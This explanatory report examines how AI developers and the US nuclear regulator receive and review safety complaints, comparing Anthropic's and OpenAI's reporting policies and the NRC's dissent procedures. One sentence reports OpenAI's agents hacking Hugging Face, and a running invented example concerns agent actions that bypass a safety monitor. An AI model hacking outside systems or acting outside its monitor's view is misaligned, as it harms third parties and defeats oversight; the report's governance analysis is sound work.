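# Correcting safety overclaims and safeguard failures: how AI organisations receive, review and act on complaints

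## What a correction pathway is and what it has to do

A correction pathway is the route from a raised concern to a recorded decision and, where needed, a repair or a public correction. Airlines, universities and nuclear regulators have had such pathways for decades under various names. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems began publishing theirs only in 2024.

AI companies make many public statements that may later need correcting. Several have published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set out their rules for managing severe risks. Some also publish risk reports, which are written cases that the risk from their models is acceptable. Both kinds of document rely on safeguards, which are measures such as monitoring, access limits or pre-release testing that are meant to stop an AI system from causing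 harm.

A correction pathway deals with overclaims and safeguard failures. An overclaim is a statement about safety, capability or compliance that is stronger than the evidence for it. A safeguard failure occurs when a safeguard is missing, switched off or weaker than its owner says.

### When one fact is both

In an invented example, a developer states publicly that its monitor, a program that checks what the company's AI agents do, reviews 99% of the agents' actions. An engineer there finds that 12% of actions never reach the monitor. The 99% figure therefore holds only for the other 88%, and the monitor reviews 0.88 × 0.99 = 87.12% of all actions. Out of a million actions, 128,800 go unreviewed, where a reader of the public statement would expect 10,000.

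The developer may not have lied, because a team that counts only the actions that reach its monitor will get 99% every time. But the engineer has found both an overclaim and a safeguard failure, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. If the developer changes the published figure to 87.1%, the statement becomes true, but some of the agents' actions still bypass the monitor. If it routes the missing actions through the monitor without telling anyone, coverage rises to 99%, but everyone who relied on the old figure is still wrong about the period before the repair. The percentage also doesn't show how dangerous the gap is, since missing 12% of actions would matter much less if they were routine file searches than if they were actions on outside systems.

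Something similar happened at Anthropic in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the company had left the filters off on its human feedback platforms, where contractors judge its models' answers. This safeguard failure was still uncorrected in February, when Anthropic published its first risk report and rated the risk from its models as very low. That rating was an overclaim. Anthropic later wrote that the report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk, and it changed the rating to low.

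Safety overclaims and safeguard failures can occur separately. A company can exaggerate test results while all its safeguards are working, and a safeguard can fail even if the company never made a public claim about it. A pathway that accepts only reports of one kind of problem will miss some cases of the other.

### Who raises concerns and who receives them

A reporter is anyone, inside or outside the organisation, who raises a concern. Staff can see logs, test results and internal arguments that nobody else can, but they can also lose their jobs for reporting. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three former safety employees say OpenAI fired them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. If the former employees are right, this was retaliation, which means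 harming a reporter because of the report.

Contractors often work on the same systems with weaker ties to the company. Outside researchers may find a fault by testing a released model or by using access that a developer gives them. An external reviewer is a person or body outside the organisation that has access in order to test its claims. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, did this when it reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. A failure can also harm people and organisations directly, as when OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Such victims may know the harm well without knowing which safeguard failed to prevent it. According to The Next Web, an outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to confirm that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained an access key and used its models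 for work nobody had assigned them.

*Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a set of voluntary guidelines from the international standards body ISO, broadly defines a whistleblower as someone who reports suspected or actual wrongdoing and reasonably believes the information is true at the time. The guidelines are for organisations of any kind, and their examples of whistleblowers include former staff, job applicants, suppliers, customers, investors and union representatives. The list is open-ended but does not mention researchers who have no dealings with the company.

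Reports go to four main kinds of body, and each can do something different with them:

- The developer can change the safeguard and the statement.
- An evaluator can withdraw or revise its own assessment, or publish its disagreement with the developer's.
- A university can examine the conduct of a researcher it employs, which matters when a safety claim rests on academic work.
- A regulator can demand records and, where the law allows, impose penalties.

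Usually only the developer can make the repair, but it also has the most to lose by admitting that one is needed. Much of a correction pathway's design is meant to make it work despite this conflict of interest.

### The steps in order

A complete pathway has seven steps. With the invented engineer as the reporter, they run like this:

1. Receive. The developer takes in the engineer's report, gives it a date and a record, and confirms to the engineer that it has arrived.
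2. Sort. Somebody does the triage, the first sorting of a report by kind, urgency and who should handle it. A gap in live monitoring is urgent in a way that an old error in a brochure is not, and the team that runs the monitor should probably not be the one to judge the report.
3. Review. A person with access to the logs checks whether 12% of actions really bypass the monitor, since when, and which ones.
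4. Decide. Someone with the authority to act records whether the report is substantiated, meaning true, in whole or part, in the judgement of whoever reviewed it. The record also states what the company will do.
5. Repair or correct. The developer reroutes the missing actions, and it also corrects the 99% in public.
6. Tell the reporter. The engineer learns the outcome and the reasons, as far as confidentiality allows.
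7. Allow a challenge. If the reviewer concludes that the 12% does not matter, the engineer can ask somebody who took no part in that decision to look again.

ISO divides the work into four steps: receiving reports, assessing them, addressing them and concluding the case. The seven steps above cover the same ground and add a right of challenge, which ISO's four steps don't include. The finer division is useful because a pathway can fail at any step. A company may investigate well but publish nothing, or fix the fault without telling the reporter, who is left to assume that nobody read the report.

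ISO's vocabulary also makes the fifth step more demanding, because it defines corrective action as action that removes the cause of a failure to meet a requirement and prevents the failure from happening again. Sending the missing 12% through the monitor would repair the gap, but corrective action would also mean finding out how agents came to run outside the monitor and changing whatever allowed it.

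The standard covers reports of wrongdoing, which it defines broadly as acts or omissions that can cause harm, including breaches of an organisation's own policies and risks to public safety. Many AI safety concerns are still hard to describe as wrongdoing. The engineer may think 87.1% coverage is too low while the head of safety thinks it is adequate, and neither has done anything wrong. This is a technical disagreement, a dispute over whether a safety decision is right, in which nobody accuses anyone of breaking a rule.

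Other fields have built separate procedures for these different situations, and four are old enough for AI developers to learn from. In whistleblowing, a person reports suspected wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, and the law may treat the report as a protected disclosure, which an employer may not punish. In a research misconduct procedure, a university or other research institution examines, in stages, an allegation that a researcher has fabricated, falsified or plagiarised work. Technical dissent procedures, which nuclear regulators and others have developed, let a specialist record a disagreement with a safety decision and get a reasoned answer. An ombudsman is an independent office that hears complaints about an organisation's conduct and can usually recommend a remedy but not order one.

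### Why AI developers began to write such policies

The immediate history starts with OpenAI's exit agreement, which Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox described on 17 May 2024. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2024) quoted, Piper wrote that the agreement forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

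In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo then reported that, according to leaked documents, Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity threat. This made it harder to believe that he had not known, though he may have signed without reading the clause. The threat had the same effect on departing employees whether or not Altman knew of it or the company ever carried it out.

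OpenAI backed down within a week. In a memo of 23 May quoted by NBC Los Angeles, it told former employees that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not do so, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also dropped those terms from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported an exception for people whose clause was mutual, meaning the company had also promised not to disparage them.

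Twelve days later, on 4 June, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its 13 signatories were current or former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the weaknesses of their own systems but have only weak duties to share this information with governments, so employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Confidentiality agreements stopped those employees from speaking to anyone except the companies. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help enough because it centres on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

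The signatories asked companies for four commitments. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or withhold vested economic benefits to punish such criticism. They should set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They should support a culture of open criticism in which staff may raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as trade secrets are protected. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it before going public.

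Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) made the fair objection that the letter's signatories offered few specifics. Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer also suggested that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. That explanation still holds at least partly after OpenAI's retreat in May, because a promise to let people criticise the company does not free them to disclose its confidential information. But the objection does show a limit of open letters. Nobody can check a general warning about recklessness the way a reviewer with the logs can check whether 12% of actions bypass a monitor.

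Over the summer, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and asked it to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted staff from speaking about risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On 1 August, US senator Charles Grassley wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and how many times since 2023 employees had asked the company's permission to give information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). OpenAI maintained that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

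That October, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy. AIWI, a group that campaigns for companies to publish such policies, says it was the first of its kind from a frontier AI company. Both AIWI and Transformer connect the policy to the dispute over the agreements, and the timing supports them. But the dispute explains the policy's publication better than it explains the reporting channel, because OpenAI (2026) states that the company opened its anonymous reporting line, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, a month before the Vox story.

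The October policy partly met the four requests. OpenAI (2024) promised no retaliation for concerns raised in good faith, offered the anonymous line, barred staff from trying to identify its users, and confirmed that employees could go to government agencies. The policy provided no route to an independent expert organisation and no protection for going public. Transformer found the text general and short on specific guarantees. It also saw a conflict of interest in channels that ran through the legal team, whose job would include defending the company.

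The policy also sent misconduct reports and other concerns to different people, which matters a good deal for safety concerns. Dedicated staff investigated reports of misconduct, meaning breaches of law or company policy, and some categories went on to the board's audit committee. Concerns about business or policy decisions, including product launches, went to the teams already responsible for the subject. Under rules like these, the invented engineer could call the false 99% a breach only by identifying a law or policy that it broke. Otherwise, the report might well go to the people who run the monitor. OpenAI also asked staff not to conduct their own review or investigation, and it is unclear whether an engineer's count of missing actions would qualify as one. The January 2026 revision lists weaknesses in monitoring among the safety concerns that staff may escalate, whether or not anyone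 has broken a rule.

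## Opening the channel: what it covers, who may use it and where a report goes

Before a developer can review concerns, it has to decide which ones to accept, who may raise them and who reads them first. Among the leading developers, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published dedicated policies on this. Anthropic's covers only reports that the company has violated its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI's covers any good-faith concern that its technology could do harm, but under the policy, most of these concerns get a lighter review than reports of misconduct.

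### Anthropic's channel for breaches of one framework

Anthropic first published its noncompliance policy in December 2025. It released a revision to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March (Anthropic, 2026). The revision added reporting channels, created a way to ask informally about a possible violation, and aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the RSP. The commitments behind the channel are in the RSP, version 3.4 of which dates from 8 July 2026.

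The informal route would suit the invented engineer, who may not know whether a monitor that misses 12% of actions breaks Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. If the engineer files a formal report, the policy requires the company to investigate it promptly, take proportionate corrective action if it is substantiated, and document both the report and the findings. Those duties don't apply to an informal question, so if a colleague answers "no, that's allowed", the matter could end there and the board might never hear of it. The informal route probably brings in questions that nobody would otherwise ask, but an engineer who wants a record would do better to file a report.

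Anthropic staff can report under their own names, for instance by e-mail, or anonymously through a hotline. The company uses NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, for anonymous reports, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

By default a report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the RSP. In December 2025 this was Jared Kaplan. The RSO knows the framework well and has the authority to get a fault repaired, which is an advantage over a hotline clerk or a lawyer. But the RSO also approves development and deployment decisions and makes judgement calls about what the RSP means. An engineer who reports that a model was released in breach of the RSP may therefore be reporting a decision that the RSO approved under the RSO's own interpretation of the policy.

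Anthropic lets staff choose a different recipient, and the choices must include at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. This second rule may add less independence than it seems to, because it does not require a director from outside management. Under the 2025 version, such reports went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who sat on the board and is the chief executive's sister. It is also hard to say when a report "concerns" the RSO, because the RSO is responsible for the whole policy.

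Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates on all reports of potential noncompliance, substantiated or not. If the company determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly rather than wait for the next quarterly update. It may also notify the public, but is not required to. If the engineer's report met both conditions, the company could repair the monitor, tell the board and leave the 99% figure uncorrected without breaking this particular rule.

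Anthropic's review of its first year under the RSP, published in October 2024, gives examples of breaches. Anthropic completed one round of model evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It also ran some evaluations without basic elicitation techniques, which are methods for drawing out everything a model can do. The delay is easy to confirm from the dates, but the missing techniques matter more because a weak test can understate a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that the risk was low. It responded to the delay by extending the limit to six months.

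A channel for reporting breaches covers only what the company's framework requires, and the company can rewrite that framework. Earlier editions of Anthropic's RSP defined each safety level by listing specific required controls. Anthropic found such lists too rigid, so for future models it now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make about risk. That may well be technically right, but it leaves employees with fewer clear rules to cite when they report a breach.

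Anthropic's staff can also use an emergency alert system for incidents of harmful use and a general forum for safety concerns (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders can report security vulnerabilities through a form, claim payment for certain faults through bug bounty programmes, or write to a user safety address. These routes suit a researcher who finds a weak safeguard, but one who finds that a published safety figure is wrong can only contact the company informally.

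### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, revised on 12 January 2026, defines misconduct as conduct that breaks the law, a regulation or company policy, or that creates a workplace health and safety risk. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Examples include weak monitoring, insufficient mitigations for known risks and gaps in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

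The misconduct track resembles an ordinary workplace inquiry. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report, typically to Compliance, Employee Relations or one of the security teams. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with colleagues, such as those in HR, and reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. OpenAI tells the reporter when the matter is resolved and, unless there are extenuating circumstances, gives them an update within 30 days of the report. For some concerns, including harassment and retaliation, OpenAI may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

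On the safety track, OpenAI prefers staff to raise concerns first in the normal course of research and launches, on the reasonable ground that such questions need a lot of context. Staff can still escalate at any time to the Compliance team, directly or through the anonymous Integrity Line. Compliance then consults subject experts on whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are and leave the matter with them, or it may take the concern to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

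OpenAI says this process "is not considered a formal investigation". Compliance tells the reporter when the review has ended, but no deadline applies. The two-day and 30-day targets apply only to the misconduct track, as does the later check for retaliation.

This design is sensible for a real difference of judgement, because an investigator should not find the head of safety at fault for holding a different opinion. It fits the engineer's report less well, because the process doesn't require anyone to check the engineer's count against the logs. The review could still help, since managers who believe the 99% figure plainly lack sufficient information.

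OpenAI also draws the line between the tracks in an odd place. It appears to count a breach of its own AI safety policies as misconduct only if the breach is intentional or also breaks the law, and it lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, its main safety framework, as an example of a safety concern. An employee's report of an accidental breach of that framework would then get the lighter review, whereas Anthropic would investigate the same report. The employee often cannot know whether a breach was intentional until someone has investigated it.

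### The two policies compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Suspected breaches of the RSP. An unpublished policy covers other misconduct. | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that the company's technology could do harm. |
| Deadlines | "Promptly", with no number of days. | For misconduct, 2 business days to acknowledge and 30 days to update. None for safety concerns. |
| Anonymity | Outside hotline that allows two-way messages. | Integrity Line, spoken or written, that allows two-way messages. |
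| Conflicts of interest | The RSO receives reports by default. Staff can choose another executive, and a board member joins if the report concerns the RSO. | OpenAI checks for conflicts before it assigns a misconduct report. The policy gives no separate process for reports about senior leaders. |
| Contractors | Written for employees and board members. How far it reaches beyond them is unclear. | Included, but they should go to their own employer first in some cases. |
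| Overclaims | Covered, by the company's own account. | Not among the listed examples. |
| Appeal | None stated. | None stated. |

The row on overclaims draws partly on a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, ranks AI companies on their safety practices. Developers reported which of five kinds of concern their policies explicitly cover. One was misleading communications to outsiders about AI capabilities, or discrepancies between public claims and internal practices. Anthropic and Meta ticked all five. OpenAI ticked the other four and left this one blank, as it had in the institute's November 2025 survey.

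The blank matches the policy's text. The policy's nearest example is a model that produces misleading outputs, which concerns the model's outputs to users rather than the company's public statements. The engineer could make a good argument that a false 99% figure creates a risk of harm because people rely on it, but somebody reporting an overclaim shouldn't have to make it.

A false figure in one of Anthropic's risk reports could plausibly breach its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets the rules for those reports. A false figure in an interview probably would not, so it would fall under the broader internal whistleblowing policy that Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute it maintains. Anthropic has not published that policy, so outsiders can't see how the company would handle a complaint about an interview.

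OpenAI includes contractors by covering anyone who provides services to the company. But a footnote asks members of its extended workforce to report to their own employer first if a concern involves no OpenAI employees and is not an emergency. In the access-key case at Anthropic, the contractors worked for data-labelling firms. Under OpenAI's rule, a co-worker who noticed something similar might have to report first to the firm whose staff were responsible, and OpenAI would depend on that firm to pass the report on. Former employees are in an even weaker position, because OpenAI did not tick them among the people its policy protects from retaliation, although an appendix extends protection to them where EU law requires it.

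The anonymous lines differ less. OpenAI says it cannot see metadata that would identify someone using its Integrity Line, but can ask that person questions through the line. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 out of 10 for anonymous two-way reporting and gave Anthropic 10. The zero looks like a mistake, since OpenAI's policy describes this feature. Neither line can do much to hide an engineer's identity if only that engineer could know about the missing 12%.

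The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks, and OpenAI none, for protecting staff who report AI risks to dedicated external safety bodies as well as to regulators. This gap matters for OpenAI's staff after the dismissals of autumn 2026. KJZZ reported that contact with outside safety organisations was part of that dispute.

### Narrow scope or broad scope

A narrow channel makes reports easier to decide. The investigator can compare the facts with a written commitment, and the board can track the number of breaches each quarter. One officer who knows the framework can handle most of the work. The company can also make staff a firmer promise to investigate every report, because few kinds of complaint qualify.

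The reporter has to work out which commitment a problem breaks, and a hazard the company did not foresee when it wrote its framework may break none. For example, Anthropic's human feedback platforms lacked filters because the company had not considered those platforms a source of risk. An employee who noticed the gap in January 2026 might well have doubted whether it was an RSP matter. That employee could have used the general forum, but the RSP's promise to investigate and document applies only to reports of potential noncompliance.

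With a broad channel, the reporter only has to describe what is wrong. This matters most early on, when nobody yet knows how serious a fault is or whose rules it breaks. OpenAI tells staff to report something even if they are unsure whether it amounts to misconduct. But many good-faith concerns will turn out to be disagreements about acceptable risk, and a company that accepts all of them can't sensibly promise to formally investigate each one. OpenAI dealt with this by promising less for the whole category of concerns, including those that rest on a checkable fact.

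A developer could accept any good-faith concern and still promise to check the factual part of it. For example, it could use logs to check whether a monitor misses 12% of actions, regardless of whether anyone broke a rule or how much risk the leadership will tolerate. This would serve people raising concerns better than either Anthropic's or OpenAI's published policy does. As the policies stand, Anthropic's channel is probably more useful to people whose concerns fall within its scope, and OpenAI's is probably more useful to everyone else.

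### AIWI's criticisms and what the companies changed

AIWI assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy with scholars and lawyers who specialise in whistleblowing, including Wim Vandekerckhove, the convenor for ISO's whistleblowing guidelines. It criticised the legal team's role, as Transformer had, and objected that staff could not tell which reports would trigger an independent investigation. OpenAI had also not committed to keeping people who made reports informed.

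AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the January revision had significantly or partly addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it called critical. The policy grew from three pages to 13. The Compliance team now coordinated the process, safety concerns became a separate category, and OpenAI committed to dates. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy when it received the group's assessment, so the criticism may have influenced the revision without prompting it.

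That verdict is somewhat generous for safety concerns. AIWI credited the new deadlines without mentioning that they apply to the misconduct track, and the Future of Life Institute likewise gave OpenAI full marks for prompt acknowledgement and feedback. The separate safety category makes clear to staff that their concerns are welcome, but it also places those concerns outside formal investigation.

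AIWI listed several gaps that remained:

- A reporter who disagrees with an outcome has no appeal and no direct path to the board's Safety and Security Committee.
- The policy does not show how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and senior executives.
- Staff cannot tell whether the promise of no retaliation is legally enforceable where no statute already protects them.
- Only the EU appendix requires a reporter's consent before OpenAI shares their identity more widely.
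- OpenAI does not commit to monitoring how well the system works.

The group also found that the policy omits several things California law requires of such a channel, including monthly updates to the person who made the report. It acknowledged that OpenAI might do some of this in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report has only the written policy to rely on.

AIWI has been gentler with Anthropic, welcoming its policy as a first step but calling it partial. It asked how the policy relates to the company's unpublished ones, how far it covers research partners and the extended workforce, and on what legal basis Anthropic describes internal reports of RSP noncompliance as protected from retaliation. The February revision added channels and the informal route. Anthropic later confirmed in its survey answer that it has a broader internal policy. This answers part of AIWI's first question,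 but staff at other companies and the public still can't read that policy.

AIWI also described Anthropic as the first AI company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. This slightly overstates how voluntary publication was, because California's requirement for an internal channel took effect the following month and AIWI itself had been campaigning for publication since July.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

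Most public information about the other developers comes from their codes of conduct and their answers to the Future of Life Institute. Google has a public code of conduct with reporting channels and a promise of no retaliation, but the institute found no public whistleblowing policy for Google DeepMind.

In the November 2025 survey, Google DeepMind gave the Future of Life Institute the strongest answers of any company. It said it accepted reports about all five kinds of concern listed, including misleading communications. It also said it acknowledged reports within seven days, gave updates within 30 and reached an outcome within 90. If it missed those deadlines, it said, people who had made reports could escalate them inside the company and to regulators or other outside parties. If accurate, these terms are better than anything in the two published policies. In 2026 the company told the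 institute that nothing had changed.

Nobody outside Google can check those answers against the policy's text, and the Future of Life Institute seems not to have relied on all of them. In its 2026 index, the institute gave Google 0 out of 10 for acknowledgement within seven days, 2 for feedback within three months and 5 for appeals. No other company scored above zero for appeals.

Meta's Whistleblower and Complaint Policy is available to its staff but not to the public. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it was also developing a protocol under which employees could report catastrophic risk, or noncompliance with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework (Meta's equivalent of the RSP), confidentially or anonymously. All reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. This resembles Anthropic's default and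 has the same conflict of interest. Meta's description includes no alternative recipient for a report about either officer.

xAI described the thinnest arrangements. It told the Future of Life Institute in November 2025 that it had an unpublished policy covering violations of laws and regulations. It ticked none of the options on safety frameworks, safety concerns or misleading claims. Staff could report anonymously, but the policy specified no technical measures to protect their identity and no timelines. The engineer at such a company would have to show that the monitor gap or the false figure was illegal before the policy explicitly covered it. Those answers may be out of date, because SpaceX has since bought xAI and the company did not answer the 2026 survey.

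## Sorting reports: broken rules and technical disagreement

Whoever receives a report has to sort it before anyone reviews it, and the category they choose can largely determine what happens next. Under OpenAI's two tracks, for instance, only a report of misconduct gets a formal investigation.

Triage often starts with splitting up the report. The invented engineer makes three points in one message about the monitor: the published 99% is wrong, 12% of the agents' actions never reach the monitor, and the company should halt the agents until it has closed the gap. Different people should probably handle these points at different speeds.

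### Urgency, kind and conflict of interest

Urgency depends on how much harm could happen during the review if the report is true. Nobody has investigated yet, so the person doing the triage has to assume it is. The monitoring gap therefore comes first, since the agents keep acting unwatched until somebody closes it. The wrong figure can wait a few days, but not months if outsiders are relying on it.

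The kind of report determines what the reviewer has to find out. If the report alleges misconduct, the reviewer has to establish what a person did and knew. A breach of the safety framework can be accidental, so the reviewer compares the facts with the company's written commitment. For a factual error, the reviewer checks the statement against the records. In a technical disagreement, both sides may accept all the facts, and the reviewer has to judge whether the decision was a good one.

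Conflicts of interest can differ for each part of the same report, as they do for the engineer's:

| Part of the report | Kind | What the reviewer asks | Who should not review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published 99% | Factual error | What share of all actions did the monitor review? | The team that produced the figure |
| The 12% gap | Safeguard failure | Which actions bypass the monitor, and since when? | The team that runs the monitor |
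| Whether to halt the agents | Technical disagreement | Is the risk acceptable until the repair is done? | The managers who kept the agents running |

These labels are provisional. The gap is also a breach if the company promised full monitoring in its framework, and the factual error may be misconduct if somebody published the 99% figure while knowing about the missing 12%. The person sorting the report may have a conflict of interest, because calling a breach a "disagreement" can spare a colleague an investigation. The simplest protection is to tell the engineer which label each part received and why, so they can object.

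### Why technical disagreement is the hard case

Suppose the head of safety accepts the engineer's count and orders a repair that will take two weeks, but lets the agents run in the meantime. They take a million actions, and 120,000 bypass the monitor. The head of safety thinks about one unmonitored action in a million would do serious damage, which gives an expected 0.12 damaging actions and, if they occur independently, an 11% chance of at least one. The engineer puts the rate at one in 100,000, which gives an expected 1.2 and a 70% chance of at least one.

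This is hard to settle from the logs. Under either estimate, a random sample of 1,000 missed actions would almost certainly contain no damaging ones. Even if the two agreed on the 11%, they could still disagree about whether it justified two weeks of lost work.

A misconduct inquiry would examine whether the head of safety had broken a rule. No rule was broken, so the inquiry would close without anyone considering whether the agents should stop. It would also make the engineer a colleague's accuser, which would give the next engineer a good reason not to report a concern.

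The people who understand the monitor best are often those who built it or approved its use, so asking experts instead may not produce an impartial review. An outside reviewer may be impartial but not know enough to judge. A procedure for technical disagreements therefore has to find people who know the subject and had no part in the decision, and then get the decision-maker to answer them.

### The Differing Professional Opinion

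The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's civil nuclear plants, has had such a procedure for decades. NRC guidance defines the procedure, called the Differing Professional Opinion (DPO), as a way to communicate a position that differs from an established agency position on a technical, legal or policy issue. The rules below come from the agency's July directive (NRC, 2023). The agency revised the programme in March 2026.

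Almost all employees and contractors could file, but they normally had to discuss the matter informally with managers first. The filing had to describe the agency's position, the filer's own view, the likely consequences of not adopting that view, and possible alternatives. Filers also rated the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. Rating urgency separately from safety significance is sensible, because a serious design flaw may not matter until a plant opens in five years.

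The programme's manager then screened the filing, aiming to finish within ten business days. Allegations of misconduct belonged with the inspector general (the agency's internal watchdog), and personal grievances went through employment procedures. The programme did not accept anonymous filings, although a manager could file on behalf of someone who wanted confidentiality. It also excluded issues that had been raised before, unless there was significant new information. If the programme's manager turned a filing away, the filer was entitled to know why and to get advice on other routes. If an issue seemed to affect public safety immediately, the programme's manager had to alert senior officials who could act at once.

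Before a full review, the manager could try to broker an agreement between the filer and the official responsible for the decision. If that failed, the agency appointed an ad hoc panel, normally of three people. The filer could list candidates in order of preference, and the panel normally included one of them. The chair was a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and could not be the filer's direct supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, the panel excluded anyone who had helped form the disputed position.

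The panel first wrote a short summary of the issues and sent it to the filer for comment and agreement. This fixed the scope of the review, so the panel could not answer an easier question than the one the filer had raised. The panel could then examine records, interview people and consult outside experts such as the national laboratories. The directive required panels to disregard the filer's qualifications and possible motives, which makes sense when the only question is whether the agency's position is sound.

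The panel's report was not binding. The head of the office or region that had produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally made the decision. That is a serious conflict of interest, which the procedure limited but did not remove. The decision-maker had to answer an independent report in writing and give reasons that an outside reader could follow. Any follow-up actions needed completion dates, and the filer received progress reports on them.

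An employee who disagreed with the decision could appeal within 15 business days, but a contractor could not. The appeal went to the NRC's executive director for operations, its top staff official, or to the commissioners if the office reported directly to them. The original decision-maker wrote a statement of views on the contested points, and the person hearing the appeal could review the matter however they chose, without a new panel. The decision on appeal was final. The appeal was added to the programme later, after a special review panel recommended one in its presentation to the NRC (2002).

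The goal for a first decision was 135 business days: 75 for the panel's report, 30 for the decision, and ten each for screening, informal settlement and appointing the panel. The goal for deciding an appeal was another 77 business days. A filer who took all 15 business days allowed for filing an appeal could wait 227 business days, or more than ten months, even if everyone else met their goals.

When a case closed, the agency put the filing, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal papers into one case file and kept it for 30 years. Filers could ask for public release, with their names removed if they wished, but management decided what to publish. A weekly report included summaries of the public cases.

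In a 2008 case, for example, an employee objected to the way NRC staff were closing a safety issue about debris that could block emergency cooling after a pipe break. On 4 November, Leeds, who ran the office that regulates reactors, appointed three people to review the objection (Leeds, 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). The employee appealed, and by July 2009 the appeal had reached the executive director, with a statement of views from Leeds. The NRC (2010) released the case file in June 2010, 19 months after the panel was appointed.

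### Non-concurrence and a case from 2026

The non-concurrence process is for employees whose job is to review and comment on draft documents, such as inspection reports (Lochbaum, 2015, *Chillin’ at the NRC*). A reviewer who disagrees with a draft can formally refuse to concur and explain why. Managers then have to summarise the objection in their own words, and the objector signs off on the summary. An employee who is still dissatisfied after the agency issues the document can file a DPO on the same concern.

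This earlier route helps because changing a draft is easier and less embarrassing than reversing a decision. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be an objection to a risk report before publication or to a launch before approval. The engineer's objection comes too late for this because the agents are already running.

One non-concurrence in 2026 concerned triage itself. NRC staff were proposing changes to reactor inspections, including the test for whether a finding is "more than minor", and someone formally objected to the new test. The staff considered the objection and disclosed it in the paper they sent to the commissioners. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the Commission approved the revisions, including the new test, on 25 March. The commissioners therefore knew of the dissent when they voted. An engineer who loses a technical argument at an AI company has no published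 assurance that the board will learn of it.

### What staff thought, and the 2026 revision

Staff have had mixed feelings about both procedures. After a 2015 survey, the NRC Office of the Inspector General reported that employees worried about negative consequences if they used either one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites a survey in which 53% of staff said their co-workers would not use non-concurrence to raise a safety concern. The Union is a critic of the agency, and the question measures beliefs about colleagues rather than what respondents would do themselves. But such beliefs can discourage people from filing whether or not they are accurate.

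The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) received replies from 2,132 of 2,802 employees. The category on differing views, which covered staff awareness of the two procedures and their perceived effectiveness, was one of only four out of 13 in which favourable answers fell short of a majority. Non-supervisors gave significantly lower scores than the agency as a whole, while senior and middle managers gave much higher ones. This difference matters because managers, who run the procedures and decide the cases, may be the last to notice that staff distrust them.

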